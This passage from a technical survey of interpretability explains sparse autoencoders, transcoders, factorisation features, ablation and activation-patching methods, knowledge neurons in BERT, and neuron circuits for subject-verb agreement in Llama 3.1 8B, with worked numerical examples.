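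NMF also can't handle negative activations, so the code shown in Ecco's *NMF* documentation sets them to zero. This does little harm in GPT-2, where GELU's output never goes below about −0.17. In a gated model, it would discard many large activations. For example, the "John" neuron promotes "John" only when its activation is negative, so all of those activations would be lost.

### Groups of neurons for the days of the week

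Semi-non-negative factorisation solves this problem by allowing negative weights in the factors but not in their strengths. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied it to feed-forward activations in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. (This is the factorisation method in the first section's table of studies, which gives the paper's earlier title.) They write

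H ≈ ZY, with Y ≥ 0

Each column z of Z is a feature, and W_out z is the vector it adds to the residual stream. Allowing negative weights means that more sets of features can fit the same activations. In the example above, (2, 0.5, −1.5) could replace the pronoun factor, with more of the second factor making up the difference. Shafran and colleagues narrow the choice by setting all but the largest weights in each feature to zero.

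To test the features, they had GPT-4o-mini describe the texts where each feature was strongest, then write five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. More than 75% of the features matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones, compared with about half expected by chance. The features did about as well as those from public sparse autoencoders and better than those from autoencoders trained on the same small dataset. The second comparison is a little unfair, because autoencoders usually need far more data.

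The features did better at steering, where researchers add a feature's vector while the model generates text and check whether the output moves towards the concept. They beat sparse autoencoder features in every layer tested and often matched or beat the difference of means, which requires labelled examples.

The features for Monday to Sunday shared a core of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. In GPT-2 large, amplifying the core raised the logits (the scores that the model turns into probabilities) of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Monday's own neurons raised the logit of "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered those of all the other days. Tuesday's own neurons raised "Tuesday" by only 0.5 and mainly suppressed the other days, lowering them by 2.2 to 3.3. A list of the top neurons for "Tuesday" could therefore consist largely of neurons for days in general.

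Shafran and colleagues extracted fewer than 500 features per layer, too few to cover everything a layer of 14,336 neurons does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that systematic comparisons with autoencoders at large scale are still limited.

### Sparse autoencoders

Factorisation usually produces fewer parts than there are neurons. But if the superposition hypothesis is right, a layer has more features than neurons, and the method can find them only if few are active at once.

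A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to do this. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the first half, the encoder, computes the strength of each feature i from the activation vector h:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (h − b) + cᵢ)

The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from those strengths:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each feature has an input vector eᵢ, a threshold cᵢ and an output direction dᵢ of length 1, while b is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

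‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises every active feature, so a larger λ leads to fewer active features. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

The two neurons that represented recipes, contracts and baseball show how this works. Let the three directions be (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and set b to zero. The encoder could then compute the strengths as ReLU(h₁ − h₂), ReLU(2.5h₁ + 2.5h₂ − 2.5) and ReLU(h₂ − h₁).

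| What is present | (h₁, h₂) | Recipes | Contracts | Baseball | Rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Contracts | (0.7, 0.7) | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0.7, 0.7) |
| Baseball | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| Recipes and baseball | (1, 1) | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | (1.75, 1.75) |

The autoencoder recovers three features from two neurons. It could also have rebuilt the contract vector from 0.7 of recipes and 0.7 of baseball, but the penalty would then have been 1.4 instead of 1. Interference is still a problem. In the last row, the autoencoder activates its contract feature and rebuilds the wrong vector.

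### What Bricken and colleagues found in 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons of their one-block model. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the researchers studied a set of 4,096 most closely.

One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where it is strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

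No single neuron matches this feature. The neuron whose activations correlate best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a tiny part. The feature's direction has weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. An analyst inspecting neurons one by one would have missed the feature. When Bricken and colleagues trained a second model from a different random start, they found a nearly identical feature in it (correlation 0.91). They chose this example partly because Arabic script is easy to recognise automatically, so it illustrates a good feature rather than a typical one.

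Features in general also did far better than neurons in the blind rating described earlier. Bricken and colleagues repeated the comparison using the language model Claude, which wrote a description of each feature or neuron and used it to predict activations on 60 new nine-token snippets. Half the snippets came from across the range of activation, so a description had to fit more than the strongest examples. Claude's predictions were again much better for features.

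### Transcoders

An SAE shows which features are present in a layer's activations but not how the layer computed them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, instead trained a network to imitate the whole layer. Their transcoder takes the layer's input x and tries to produce its output m:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

m̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The loss is ‖m − m̂‖² plus the same kind of penalty on the active features. The formulas are nearly the same as an SAE's, but the target is now the layer's output.

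This makes connections between layers much easier to work out. If an earlier feature has strength z and output vector d, and a later feature has input vector e, the direct contribution of the first to the second is

z × (d · e)

Only z depends on the text; the product d · e is fixed after training, so it describes the connection for every input. With SAEs, the path from one feature to the next goes through all of a layer's neurons, and its strength changes from text to text. Fixed weights can also show, without any example texts, what a feature responds to. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the tokens with the strongest direct effect included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of Slavic surnames.

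To check whether transcoder features were readable, Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, too small a difference to favour either method. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also describes cross-layer transcoders, in which features computed from one layer's input help predict the outputs of all later feed-forward layers.

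A transcoder learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input without using the neurons' activations. It may compute that output differently from the layer, so a circuit built from its features directly describes the transcoder, and describes the model only as far as the transcoder's imitation is accurate.

### Features for grammar, meaning and style

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) used learned features to look for 99 linguistic phenomena in English and 46 in Chinese, from the past tense to politeness and metaphor, a much wider range than most probing studies covered. For each phenomenon, they collected 50 sentences that contain it and 50 minimally edited versions that don't, for example by changing "is eaten" to "eats" to remove the passive. They ran these through Llama 3.1 8B and used SAEs trained on the states passed between blocks, not on feed-forward neurons. The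 feed-forward part of layer 10 may therefore contribute nothing to a passive feature found in that layer.

The first of their two scores measures how well a feature represents a phenomenon. It combines two probabilities:

- **Sufficiency (PS):** among pairs where the feature is off for the edited sentence, the share where it is on for the original.
- **Necessity (PN):** among pairs where the feature is on for the original, the share where it is off for the edited sentence.

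The Feature Representation Confidence is their harmonic mean:

FRC = 2 × PS × PN / (PS + PN)

Suppose a feature is on for 40 of the 50 passive sentences and also for the edited versions of five of those 40. Then PS is 35/45, PN is 35/40, and the FRC is 0.82.

This happens to be the average Jing and colleagues report for English syntax. The averages for English morphology, semantics and pragmatics were 0.75, 0.78 and 0.79. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers picked the best of a huge number of features using the same 50 pairs. Minimal pairs also allow shortcuts. For example, a feature that responds to the word "is" could score well on the passive if most of the edits remove that word.

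The second score, Feature Intervention Confidence (FIC), measures control. Jing and colleagues set a feature to 10 to strengthen a phenomenon or to 0 to weaken it, and GPT-4o judged whether the phenomenon became more or less prominent in the model's text. They did the same with random features from the same layer. If T and R are the success rates for the target and random features, the two effects are

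E_enhance = (T − R) / (1 − R)

E_ablate = (T − R) / T

The FIC is the harmonic mean of these effects, with a penalty if either is negative.

| Phenomenon | Strengthened: target / random (%) | Weakened: target / random (%) | FIC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 60 / 32 | 44 / 20 | 46.9 |
| Linking verb | 52 / 24 | 48 / 40 | 22.9 |
| Causality | 32 / 20 | 40 / 36 | 12.0 |
| Past tense | 12 / 4 | 48 / 44 | 8.3 |
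| Simile | 72 / 52 | 48 / 52 | 6.9 |

Strengthening the features worked to some degree for all five phenomena, but weakening them clearly worked only for politeness. With about 50 outputs per test, a gap of 4 points could easily be due to chance. Jing and colleagues suggest that other features compensate when one is missing. However, when they changed up to four simile or politeness features at once, the effect barely grew. The scores are therefore much better evidence that the model represents these phenomena than that the chosen features control them.

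*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) also uses SAEs, searching five models for features that respond to broken grammatical rules in minimal pairs from BLiMP. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, by Deng, Wan and colleagues, finds features strongly tied to particular languages and offers them as a more reliable alternative to language neurons.

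### Lost information, splitting and absorption

An autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly. Bricken and colleagues measured the effect of these errors by replacing the model's original activations with the rebuilt ones. With 4,096 features, the model kept 79% of the benefit it normally gets from the feed-forward layer. With 131,072 features, or 256 per neuron, it kept 94.5%.

Some of the error comes from the penalty. If a feature's true strength is a and its estimated strength is f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, a feature with a true strength of 1 is estimated at 0.9.

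Features also change with the size of the dictionary, which is the full set of features. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) in a dictionary of 512 features, three in one of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. One of their dictionaries had over a hundred features that mainly responded to "the" in different contexts. A general feature for "the" in mathematical text promoted words like "denominator", while a larger dictionary had one for "the" in machine learning text that promoted "dataset" and "classifier". Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting and interpret it as larger dictionaries covering the same concepts in finer detail. Shafran and colleagues found the reverse when they factorised their features again, and individual days merged into groups such as the weekend. The number of features found for a concept therefore depends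 partly on a setting that the analyst chose.

Absorption is more troublesome, because it leaves unexpected gaps in a feature. Suppose "queen" contains one unit of a "female" direction and one unit of a "royal" direction at right angles to it. Using both features adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single "queen" feature pointing halfway between them adds only √2, or about 1.4. Training may therefore create a "queen" feature and stop the "female" feature from firing on "queen", though it still fires on "woman". An analyst who used the "female" feature to detect female people would miss queens. The Arabic feature has gaps that look similar. It did not fire on several examples of the prefix "al-", and a different Arabic feature fired on exactly those examples.

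Training also takes a lot of data. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors for a layer of 512 neurons, and found that more data made the features sharper. Some features stopped firing during training, so the researchers had to reset them periodically.

### Learned features against simple probes

In 2025, two groups tested whether this effort is worthwhile when the analyst already knows which concept to look for. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 500 concepts, drawn from the published labels of SAE features, for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, a language model generated the training texts, and the supervised methods learned from only 144 examples.

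The detection score below is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and is high only if the text expresses the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
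| SAE feature, chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The SAEs initially did very badly at detection, scoring 0.695. The score rose to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used the training texts to choose the best feature, so most of the gap with better methods came from poor labels. The remaining gap is small, but the SAE features barely beat counting words, which isn't impressive. For steering, SAE features did better than the linear probe and worse than the difference of means, and all three did much worse than asking the model in the prompt.

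Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test of detection on 113 yes-or-no datasets. They trained a probe on the SAE features whose means differed most between the two classes, and compared it with five standard methods applied directly to the activations. To imitate a real analyst, they picked the best method on validation data and checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final result. On average it did not, even with very few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

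A feature for "living room" detected the phrase in English almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. Its score dropped to 0.64 when the phrase was translated into French, because the feature was inactive on the French words.

A more favourable example comes from CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One SAE feature fired on ungrammatical text, but its activations often didn't match the labels. About 25% of the labels were wrong, according to a majority vote of three language models. On those sentences, the feature was more accurate than a probe trained on the original labels, presumably because the probe had learned some of the labelling errors. But Kantamneni and colleagues later found that an ordinary probe could also have revealed that the labels were unreliable.

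In 2024, however, an Anthropic team led by Bricken reported that probes on SAE features slightly outperformed ordinary ones. That team used each feature's maximum over all the tokens in a text, while Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the maximum, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. Their share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use all tokens. Gallifant and colleagues found that SAE probes outperformed ordinary ones on safety-related texts, but their SAE probes used many tokens and the ordinary probes used only one.

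A better defence is that SAEs are mainly meant to discover concepts rather than detect known ones. A probe can only find what someone has labelled, whereas the SAE learned an Arabic feature without labels. Wu and colleagues make a similar point, and suggest that better labels might improve the results. Kantamneni and colleagues, who include developers of SAE methods, also don't regard their results as a case against SAEs in general. Marks and colleagues, for instance, used circuits of SAE features to find and remove bias in a classifier. A simple probe takes fewer resources and is the safer choice for a linguist who wants to know where a model represents tense, but it can't replace an SAE for one who doesn't yet know what to look for.

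### Whole-layer results or new neurons

A learned feature is a direction through the whole layer. Its strength depends on a weighted sum of all the activations, and its output direction can involve any number of neurons. A finding about such a feature is therefore a whole-layer result, as defined in the first section.

In practice, researchers treat a learned feature like a neuron. It has one number per token, a fixed input vector and a fixed output vector, just like a hidden unit in a ReLU layer. They read the texts that activate it most strongly, list the words it promotes, use a language model to describe it and set it to zero. All the problems with describing neurons carry over. A description based on the strongest examples can be just as wrong for a feature, and the choice of text affects both which features are learned and which examples the analyst sees.

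Some transcoder features closely match single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the features of 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the layers they imitate. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output vectors point in nearly the same directions as those of one neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up between 6% and 37% of the dictionary, depending on the model's size, but between 58% and 83% of all feature activations. They were much rarer in early layers. A typical neuron feature fired about a third as often as its neuron, in a subset of the same contexts, so it resembles the neuron with its weaker activations removed.

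Neuron features are also more stable. In a set of transcoders with about 32,000 features, 94% of neuron features had a close match in a second training run, compared with about 9% of other features. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the layer. Their figures for larger dictionaries weaken this conclusion a little, because about 22,000 features out of a million recurred, and more than half of those were not neuron features.

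The remaining features can still be useful. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each one. In 75.6% of cases, the text that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the phrase. For neurons, the figure was close to zero, although their detection score averaged 0.988. A neuron can separate a phrase from most other text while responding more strongly to something else, much like the three neurons for "social security". In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%, so some of the benefit of a dictionary in a small model may be available from single neurons in a larger one.

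## Intervening on neurons and on whole layers

A neuron or learned feature can detect a phrase almost perfectly and still have no effect on the model's next word. To test for an effect, researchers change activations while the model is running and compare the output with and without the change. They can change one neuron, a list of neurons, or the layer's whole activation vector along a single direction. They also have to choose replacement values, and this choice can reverse the result.

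### Five edits to the same layer

In the earlier example, the difference between two neurons' activations, h₁ − h₂, marks a noun as singular (1) or plural (−1), and their sum is higher for common words. A later layer treats a noun as singular whenever the difference is above zero.

The analyst wants to know whether neuron 1 matters for grammatical number. The model is processing a rare singular noun, with activations (1, 0). A second sentence contains a common plural noun, with activations (2, 3).

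| Edit | Activations | Difference (number) | Sum (how common) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Set neuron 1 to zero | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Set neuron 1 to its average | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Copy neuron 1 from the plural noun | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Copy both neurons from the plural noun | (2, 3) | −1 | 5 |
| Copy only the difference | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 |

After the first edit, the later layer treats the noun as plural, so neuron 1 seems to matter. After the second, the layer still treats the noun as singular, so neuron 1 seems irrelevant. The third edit makes the noun look even more singular, although the new value comes from a plural noun. This happens because neuron 1 also responds to common words, and the plural noun is the more common of the two.

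Copying both neurons makes the noun plural but also turns a rare word into a common one. Only the last edit changes number without changing anything else. Its result, (0, 1), is what this layer computes for a rare plural noun.

### Zero and average values

Zero ablation, which sets a neuron's activation to zero, works well if the neuron is inactive most of the time. It can mislead when zero is an unusual value. Suppose a neuron's activation stays close to 5 on all text. Later layers have adapted to this constant contribution, so removing it may harm every kind of prediction. An analyst who tested only verbs might wrongly conclude that the neuron handles subject-verb agreement.

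Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of texts, which would leave this neuron almost unchanged. But the average can be a value that a neuron rarely or never takes, such as 5 for a neuron that is 0 on singular nouns and 10 on plural ones. Later layers might respond to 5 as they do to 10, and the edit would then make the model treat every noun as plural instead of removing the information about number. The average also depends on which texts the analyst chose.

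Neither kind of ablation reliably detects backups. If either of two neurons is enough to make the model choose "are", removing only one doesn't change that choice, so an analyst who removes neurons one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

### Activations from a paired sentence

Researchers can copy activations from another input instead of inventing values. To study subject-verb agreement, they run "The parents" and "The parent" through the model, store the activations from the second run, and insert some of them into the first. If the model then gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The parents", the copied activations were enough to change the verb from plural to singular.

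This test is more specific than ablation. Neurons that respond to nouns in general, or to words for family members, have about the same activation in both runs, so copying their activations has almost no effect. But the result applies only to this contrast, and the two sentences may differ in unintended ways. For example, "parent" and "parents" differ in spelling and frequency as well as in grammatical number. Each copied value is realistic by itself, but the mixture of old and new values may not be, as with (2, 0) in the table.

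### Swapping one direction

Let u be a direction of length 1, h the activation vector in the current sentence and h′ the vector in the paired one. Swapping only the part of the vector that lies along u gives

h_new = h + (u · (h′ − h)) u

This makes the vector match h′ along u and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. In the table, u is (1, −1)/√2 and h′ − h is (1, 3). Their dot product is −√2, so the edit adds (−1, 1) to h = (1, 0), giving (0, 1).

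In a real layer, the analyst doesn't know u in advance. Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger, Wu and colleagues, finds u by training. It starts with a random direction, makes the swap for many pairs of sentences and runs the rest of the model on the edited vectors. It then adjusts u so that the model more often gives the answer that belongs to the paired sentence. The model's weights stay fixed. If one direction is not enough, the method can learn several directions at right angles to each other and swap them together.

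This search looks for a direction that changes the output, whereas a probe looks for one that predicts the labels, which may not affect the output. But the search can find a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose neuron A is 2 on singular nouns and 0 on plural ones, but later layers ignore it. Neuron B promotes "are" when it is active, but it is 0 on every noun. Neither neuron plays any part in agreement, and the model gets the number from somewhere else.

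Swapping the component along (1, −1)/√2 from a plural noun, (0, 0), into a singular one, (2, 0), gives (1, 1). Neuron B is now active, and the model may switch to "are". This would count as a success in the search, although the edit itself created the connection between number and the verb.

Copying the whole vector would expose the mistake, because it replaces (2, 0) with (0, 0), which leaves neuron B inactive and the verb unchanged. Analysts should be suspicious when swapping one direction has an effect that swapping the whole layer does not. Testing the direction on new sentences is also necessary, particularly if the search learned many directions, but it would not catch this error because the artificial connection works on them too.

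### Knowledge neurons in BERT

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) zeroed and doubled neuron activations to test whether a handful of neurons express a fact. Each fact consisted of two entities and a relation, such as Ireland, Dublin and "capital", which they turned into prompts like "The capital of Ireland is ___". They used 27,738 facts from 34 relations, with an average of between eight and nine prompt wordings per relation. They ran the prompts through BERT base and examined the feed-forward neurons at the blank.

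They scored each neuron with integrated gradients:

Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ (∂P(αw̄)/∂w) dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's actual activation, and P(αw̄) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has a fraction α of that activation. The formula multiplies w̄ by the average slope of P as the activation rises from zero to w̄. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps.

The slope at w̄ alone could be misleading. Suppose P rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, and the actual activation is 3. The slope at 3 is zero, so the neuron would seem not to matter. The average slope between 0 and 3 is 0.2, which gives a score of 0.6.

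That score is also the amount of probability that the model would lose if the neuron were zero. This is no coincidence, because integrating a slope gives the total change:

Attr(w) = P(w̄) − P(0)

Apart from the error of the approximation, the method therefore ranks neurons by the effect of zeroing each one separately.

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least 20% of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons shared by at least a set percentage of the differently worded prompts for the same fact. They started at 70% and adjusted this threshold for each relation until its facts had between two and five neurons on average. Because the researchers chose that range, the overall average of 4.13 neurons per fact is not evidence that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

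When Dai and colleagues ranked neurons by attribution score, two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. When they ranked neurons by activation instead, as a baseline, the averages were 2.85 and 1.92, so many of the most active neurons were active regardless of the fact.

They then changed all of a fact's neurons at once and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer.

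| | Neurons chosen by attribution | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Activations set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

If the correct answer had a probability of 60%, a 29% relative reduction would lower it to about 43%, which may still be the highest of any word. Zeroing the neurons also partly repeats the criterion used to select them. Doubling their activations is a more independent test, because the attribution score uses only activations up to the original value.

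Dai and colleagues also measured activations on text from outside the prompts. They collected web pages that mentioned both entities of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and replaced the answer with a blank. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these texts, compared with 0.019 on texts that mentioned only the first entity and −0.018 on random ones. For the neurons chosen by activation, the averages on the same three kinds of text were 2.472, 2.312 and 2.244.

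The two neurons for Dublin were most active on a text about a trip to the capital and largest city of Ireland. They were much less active on one that called Dublin an iconic destination, so they may respond to the relation "capital of" more than to the city. A neuron that responds to any missing place name could also have passed the test, because in the control texts that mentioned only the first entity, the blank replaced a random word.

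### The same method applied to grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, repeated the search for a rule of grammar. They used 1,000 minimal pairs from BLiMP in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with the next noun, as in "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". The pairs contain 283 determiner-noun combinations, and Niu and colleagues put each one into all 1,000 sentences so that the search covered many contexts.

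In BERT, one neuron in the tenth of the 12 layers was identified for every combination with "these" or "those". Another, in the eleventh layer, was identified for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Neither was identified for combinations of the opposite grammatical number.

Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely before a noun and most singular ones more likely. The effect extended to words that were not used in the search, such as "both", "several" and "every". The probabilities of words that do not express number changed little. Zeroing the singular neuron had a weaker effect in the opposite direction.

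These two neurons look at least as convincing as the ones for facts when judged by probabilities. Niu and colleagues still argue, for three reasons, that neither kind of neuron stores knowledge.

First, the edits rarely changed which word the model preferred. On the four sets of minimal pairs they report, zeroing the neurons lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points, with the largest drop from 100% to 94.8%. For facts, they cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

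This is a good argument that BERT doesn't store the rule only in a few neurons, but a much weaker argument that feed-forward layers don't store it at all. BERT base has 36,864 hidden units, and zeroing one or two of them leaves all the others in place. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

Their second reason is that the plural neuron doesn't follow the grammatical rule. Zeroing it also made "scattered" less likely, even though "scattered rioting" is grammatical. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together. It could also represent the meaning "more than one", since things have to be numerous to be scattered. Either way, "plural agreement" would be too narrow a description.

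The third reason concerns Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method by Meng and colleagues that changes a feed-forward layer's weights instead of its activations. On three relations in GPT-2 XL, ROME changed the target statement 96% to 100% of the time, but the change often didn't extend to equivalent statements. After an edit to make Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed a sentence beginning with "Ottawa" by calling it the capital of Canada. After an edit to make it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

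A grammatical edit by Niu and colleagues was just as narrow. They edited the model to use "is" instead of "are" after "The authors near the taxi drivers". The model then also used "is" after "The authors near the dancers", but it still used "are" after "The pilots near the dancers". The edit had changed the verb that follows "The authors", but not the model's general rule for plural subjects.

Niu and colleagues propose that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", which favour certain words in certain contexts. This describes ROME's effects well. But a model could store the link from Canada to Ottawa separately from the link from Ottawa to Canada, so editing one would leave the other unchanged. The weights would still contain the information, whether or not it counts as knowledge.

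They also suggest that facts and grammar depend on the same mechanism, partly because both searches found neurons in the top layers. But the method would probably find top-layer neurons whatever the mechanism is, because it examines neurons only at the blank, where the model has to produce the answer. It would miss neurons in earlier layers that process "horses" or "Ireland" at those words.

Niu and colleagues looked at other positions with causal tracing, also from Meng and colleagues. The analyst adds random noise to the tokens that determine the answer, so that the model answers incorrectly, then restores one internal state at a time to see which ones bring back the correct answer. Meng and colleagues had found that middle feed-forward layers retrieve a fact and later attention layers copy it to the output. Niu and colleagues did not find this division for agreement or for many facts.

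Edits can also damage unrelated knowledge, so an evaluation should measure that as well. However, an edit with no side effects isn't necessarily precise, because editing a neuron that does nothing would also leave other knowledge intact. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) describes a rival method whose neurons had the least effect on other knowledge but were also less effective at suppressing the target.

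### Agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues used a more demanding test, which asks whether a small set of neurons can preserve the model's behaviour when all the others lose their information. They took the agreement benchmark of Marks and colleagues, which has four templates:

| Template | Sentence | Verb | Paired sentence | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | The parent | is |
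| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

For each template, they used 300 pairs to choose the neurons and another 40 to test them. They measured the model's preference by the logit difference m, the score for the correct verb minus the score for the verb that fits the paired sentence. An edit that raises the scores of all verbs by the same amount does not change m.

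A circuit here is the list of the k neurons with the highest attribution scores. The same neuron at two different words counts as two entries. To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues replaced every neuron outside it with its average activation and measured m again. The two scores are

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

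In m(circuit), only the neurons in the circuit keep their own activations. In m(rest), only the neurons outside the circuit keep theirs, and in m(none), no neurons keep theirs. Each m is an average over the test sentences. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name.

These invented logits for "The parents" show how the scores work:

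| Neurons with their own activations | "are" | "is" | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (the normal model) | 14.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| None | 9.5 | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| Only the circuit | 12.5 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| Only the rest | 11.0 | 9.8 | 1.2 |

The faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, and the completeness is (1.2 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.2. The circuit preserves 80% of the neurons' effect on the preference, and the other neurons still produce 20% without it.

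The two scores don't have to add up to 1. If the model had a backup for the entire circuit, both could be close to 1, and an analyst who looked only at faithfulness would miss the backup.

Faithfulness can also be above 1. Some neurons may push towards the wrong verb, and a circuit that leaves them out will favour the right one more strongly than the full model does. If m(circuit) were 5.0, the faithfulness would be 1.29. Because the formula uses averages, a circuit that overshoots on half the sentences and fails on the rest can still score 1.

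When the circuit consists of feed-forward neurons, the attention layers still run and move information about the subject to the position before the verb. The faithfulness score doesn't measure this contribution, so a score of 1 doesn't mean that the neurons alone produce the model's behaviour.

### Two ways to choose the neurons

Arora and colleagues first scored the neurons with a version of integrated gradients. If a neuron's activation is v in the original sentence and v′ in the paired one, its score is

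IG = (v − v′) × average slope of m between v′ and v

They estimated the slope at ten points and averaged the scores over the training pairs. Dai and colleagues started from zero and measured the probability of the answer, while this version starts from the paired sentence and measures the logit difference. The score therefore estimates how much m depends on the difference between v and v′, so a neuron with the same activation in both sentences scores zero.

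The second method, RelP, requires only one pass backwards through the model instead of ten. It replaces the nonlinear steps with linear ones that give the same results on the current sentence. It does this by holding three quantities at their current values, namely the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step and the logistic factor in Swish. The score is then

RelP = (v − v′) × slope of m in the simplified model

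Gated neurons need a further correction. Suppose a neuron has a gate input of 2 and a linear input of 3. Its activation is 2 × 0.88 × 3, or 5.3, where 0.88 is the logistic factor. If that factor is held fixed, multiplying each input by its slope gives 5.3 for the gate input and another 5.3 for the linear input, which together are twice the activation. RelP therefore halves both slopes, so that each input gets half the activation, about 2.6.

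Because RelP holds the attention weights fixed, it doesn't count a neuron's effect on later attention, such as making a later layer attend to the subject instead of a nearer noun. But the simplified model is used only to rank neurons. Arora and colleagues tested the chosen circuits in the original model, where omitting an important neuron would lower a circuit's scores.

### Circuits of neurons and of learned features

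The hundredfold advantage of hidden units over feed-forward outputs was measured with integrated gradients. In that experiment, circuits of hidden units were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. With RelP, this gap closed, and about 200 hidden units were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. These are a tiny share of the model's neurons, and the same neuron can be counted once for each word.

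The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and each had eight times as many features as there were entries in the vectors it was trained on. RelP slightly improved the circuits from SAEs trained on feed-forward outputs, but not those from SAEs trained on the residual stream.

The comparison favoured SAEs in one respect, because Arora and colleagues let a circuit include an SAE's reconstruction error as a single unit if its attribution score was high enough. That unit can contain information from the whole vector. However, the SAEs decomposed the feed-forward output, the attention output or the residual stream, not the hidden units. An SAE trained on the hidden units might have produced even smaller circuits.

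The result removes one reason to train an SAE for this kind of work. If features and neurons give circuits of the same size, using neurons avoids reconstruction error and the need for a second network. This doesn't show that the 200 neurons are as easy to understand as 200 features, because faithfulness depends only on the model's output, not on what the units mean.

A list of neurons also leaves out the connections between them. Arora and colleagues took the top 1,000 neurons, scored the connections with RelP and removed the weakest. They had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%. That is too many for a person to read, and they acknowledge that even the neurons in a reasonably comprehensive circuit are too many to interpret easily.

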